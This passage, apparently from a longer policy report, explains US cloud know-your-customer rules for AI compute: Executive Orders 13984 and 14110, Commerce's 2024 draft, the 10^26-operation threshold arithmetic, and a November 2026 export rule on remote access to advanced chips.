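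Much of the disagreement arises because the rule is meant both to keep attackers off American servers and to help investigators when attackers get through. Kelly and Saade accepted that identity records could help investigators, but they considered prevention more important. The government's argument about tracing attackers and finding victims applies once prevention has failed. A provider with an abuse deterrence program could still give investigators payment details and login addresses, but might have no verified name to go with them.

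## How the cloud rule became a proposal for overseeing AI training

### Identity checks for the largest customers

Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, was aimed at hackers, who don't need much computing power to break into a network. In October 2023 Egan and Heim proposed using identity checks to oversee AI training. Cloud providers would verify only customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models, and would report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim suggested building on the 2021 order, under which the Commerce Department was already working on identity checks for cloud customers.

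Egan and Heim were worried about a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and providers had no duty to find out who was renting them. Some members of Congress wanted to ban these rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they thought American providers would lose business while China developed its own supply. They preferred to monitor large rentals and restrict them where necessary. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to chips at any time, which a seller can't do after shipping them to China.

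Under their scheme, the duty would begin at a threshold of total computing operations. Providers could count operations fairly easily because they already bill by the chip-hour, which can be converted into a number of operations. The government would revise the threshold from time to time as developers found ways to train models with less compute.

Egan and Heim noted that Microsoft had already proposed a similar idea. Microsoft had asked Commerce in 2021 to walk back the original plan, but the two positions are compatible, because a provider can object to checking every foreign customer and still accept checks on the few who train very large models. It is not known whether AWS made the same distinction.

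### What providers would report

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. In it he directed Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person uses American IaaS to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this as building on Executive Order 13984. Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The bureau included the reporting requirement in its January 2024 draft, so a docket Commerce had opened to deal with hackers now also covered AI training.

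A provider would have to report any transaction with a foreign person if it knew the transaction "results or could result in" the training of such a model, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and Commerce could infer that awareness if a provider ignored the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. If a foreign AI company rented 40,000 advanced chips for three months, the provider could not avoid the reporting duty by not asking what they were for.

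The words "could result in" are harder to apply. A weather institute might rent the same chips to run forecasts, but it could also train a large model on them. The provider presumably would not have to report the institute if it had good reason to think the institute would only run forecasts, but the wording leaves some doubt.

Under Biden's order, each report had to identify the foreign person and disclose the training run, and Commerce could ask for more. Foreign resellers would report to their American provider, which would pass the reports on to Commerce and cut off any reseller that refused. Providers would keep ordinary identity files themselves, but the AI reports would go to the government even if no one suspected the customer of wrongdoing.

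#### Which models would count

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a two-part definition of a covered model. The model would have to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a powerful general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks, or have other "technical parameters of concern". It would also need capabilities that could aid or automate some part of malicious cyber activity. The proposal's examples include finding software vulnerabilities, spreading disinformation, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving attackers access.

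The second part would exclude few large models, since a model that writes good business emails can also write good phishing emails. In *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Morrison Foerster observed that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models. Which models the duty covered would therefore depend mostly on the technical conditions, which the draft left for the Secretary of Commerce to publish and update. Until they were published, Biden's order set the test at more than 10²⁶ operations on a computing cluster above a certain size.

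The draft also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which could include small jobs. Suppose Karta, the hypothetical mapping company in Zagreb, downloaded a very large model and trained it a little further on Croatian street names. Karta would use very little compute. But the bureau said the technical conditions might refer to the compute used to pre-train a model, meaning the original stage of training, which uses the most compute. Read literally, the draft could then require a report on Karta's small job. The Secretary could have avoided this by counting only the compute that the customer rents.

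### How much compute is 10²⁶ operations?

The number of chips needed for 10²⁶ operations depends on each chip's speed and how much of that speed the developer uses. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the number precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 34 percent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.

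- One chip in 90 days: 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations
- Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (2.6 × 10²¹) ≈ 38,000

The customer would need more chips if their peak speed were lower, for example about 63,000 at 6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Under either assumption, the number is in the tens of thousands.

Renting 38,000 chips for 90 days is about 82 million chip-hours, which would cost the customer about $164 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. If Karta rented eight H100s for a month, it would perform about 7 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1/14,000 of the threshold.

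### Why large customers are easier to check

Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that focusing on the most advanced AI would limit the rules to a small set of customers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A rule this narrow avoids several objections to the 2021 plan, including the difficulty of picking out foreigners among millions of routine sign-ups. A provider about to reserve 38,000 chips for one customer has time to find out who the customer is, and probably needs to do so anyway to make sure it gets paid. The check would cost a tiny fraction of the contract price.

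The privacy problem is also smaller, because providers would not have to collect passport scans from dissidents renting a server for a blog. A company spending $164 million is less likely than Karta to leave to avoid filling out a form. False names would be less useful, since a hacker can rent a $20 server for an afternoon with a stolen card, but it is much harder to pay for tens of thousands of chips without leaving a trail of contracts and bank transfers.

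Providers also seem to have much of the information they would need. Heim and colleagues concluded that billing records and basic data about how customers use the hardware would probably let providers recognise a large training run and estimate its size. Providers could not tell what data the customer was training on, or whether it had tested the model for particular dangers, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues also warned that methods for classifying workloads still had to be made robust against customers who try to disguise what they are running.

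A customer could divide a training run among several providers so that each sees too little to report, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to work together and with the government. A customer could also use a shell company, or train in a country without such rules, so Heim and colleagues considered international adoption essential. They also wanted the rules to cover AI companies that own their data centres, and American customers training frontier models, since domestic developers could also produce dangerous models.

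The narrower scheme would do almost nothing about the hackers who prompted the 2021 order, because their servers would fall far below the threshold. Commerce's 2024 draft would have kept general identity checks, requiring customer identification programs for foreign accounts of every size in addition to the AI report, so the objections to the broad rule still applied.

Commenters also objected to the AI report. In *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, the law firm Akin Gump reported that some wanted Commerce to abandon the disclosure requirements, while others wanted it to narrow the range of products and providers. Another concern was that honest AI developers would move to non-American providers to avoid the identification requirements. A large developer might have more reason than Karta to negotiate with a foreign provider, but it would have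 to find one with tens of thousands of suitable chips.

### What happened to the orders and the draft

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the AI-training report. He left his own Executive Order 13984 in force, so Commerce still has instructions to propose identity checks and authority to impose special measures.

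The position of foreign resellers is less clear. The duty to make them verify their customers came from Biden's order, but Trump's 2021 order already refers to verifying any foreign "sub-lessee", which could describe someone who rents from a reseller. Commerce might be able to justify some reseller checks on that basis.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule, although Akin Gump had expected one. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the draft as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce may have since withdrawn the draft or left it pending, but either way it does not require AWS or any other provider to check its customers. If Commerce returned to the draft, an executive order would still authorize the identity checks, but the AI report would need a new legal basis.

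### The export rule of November 2026

Commerce eventually acted on rented AI chips through export controls. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers compute for companies whose ultimate parent company is in one of those countries.

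Before this, Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not legally import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The new rule narrows that exception by making the right to ship or transfer the chips depend on who will use them remotely.

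Under the rule, a data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the data centre begins providing significant compute to Chinese customers, even if it does so only after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

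The rule differs from the 2024 draft in most of the ways that matter to a cloud provider:

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, through two executive orders | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Who has duties | US IaaS providers and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters, data centres and chip manufacturers |
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers, with reports on those training large AI models | Companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |
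| Customer checks | A fixed list of identity details, which providers must verify | "Robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control |
| Main requirement | Keep records and report AI training | Get a licence |

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Commerce cited the 2018 act as its authority to skip the usual notice and comment. The rule already binds cloud companies, which have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. They were able to comment on the earlier plan twice before it had any legal force.

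#### A much lower threshold

The 2026 threshold measures computing speed, whereas the 10²⁶ threshold measures the total work in a training run. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s.

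At 34 percent of peak speed, 750 chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or one-fiftieth of 10²⁶. The rule can therefore apply to much smaller rentals than Biden's provisional test would have covered. It also makes some forms of splitting harder, because the limit applies to data centres networked to work as a unit as well as to single ones. But it would not affect a Chinese hacker renting one ordinary server, the kind of customer the 2021 order was meant to identify.

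Karta would have little to worry about even if a Chinese company bought it. Its new parent would make it a restricted customer, but its two map servers would be far below the limit.

#### What the rule means for AWS

AWS argued in 2024 that identity checks could drive customers to foreign cloud companies. That argument has less force against the 2026 rule, because the controls apply wherever the chips are used. A Chinese AI company that left AWS for a Malaysian provider would face the same limit if that provider used covered American chips. It could still switch to a provider with Chinese chips, so some business could move beyond American controls.

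The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that they will be diverted. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. The exemption could help AWS equip data centres in those countries, but it applies to the five-country requirement and would not by itself allow AWS to provide significant compute to Chinese companies.

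The Bureau of Industry and Security called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" on chip exports and opened a separate docket for comments. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Neither Johnson nor Stan reported a response from AWS or Amazon.
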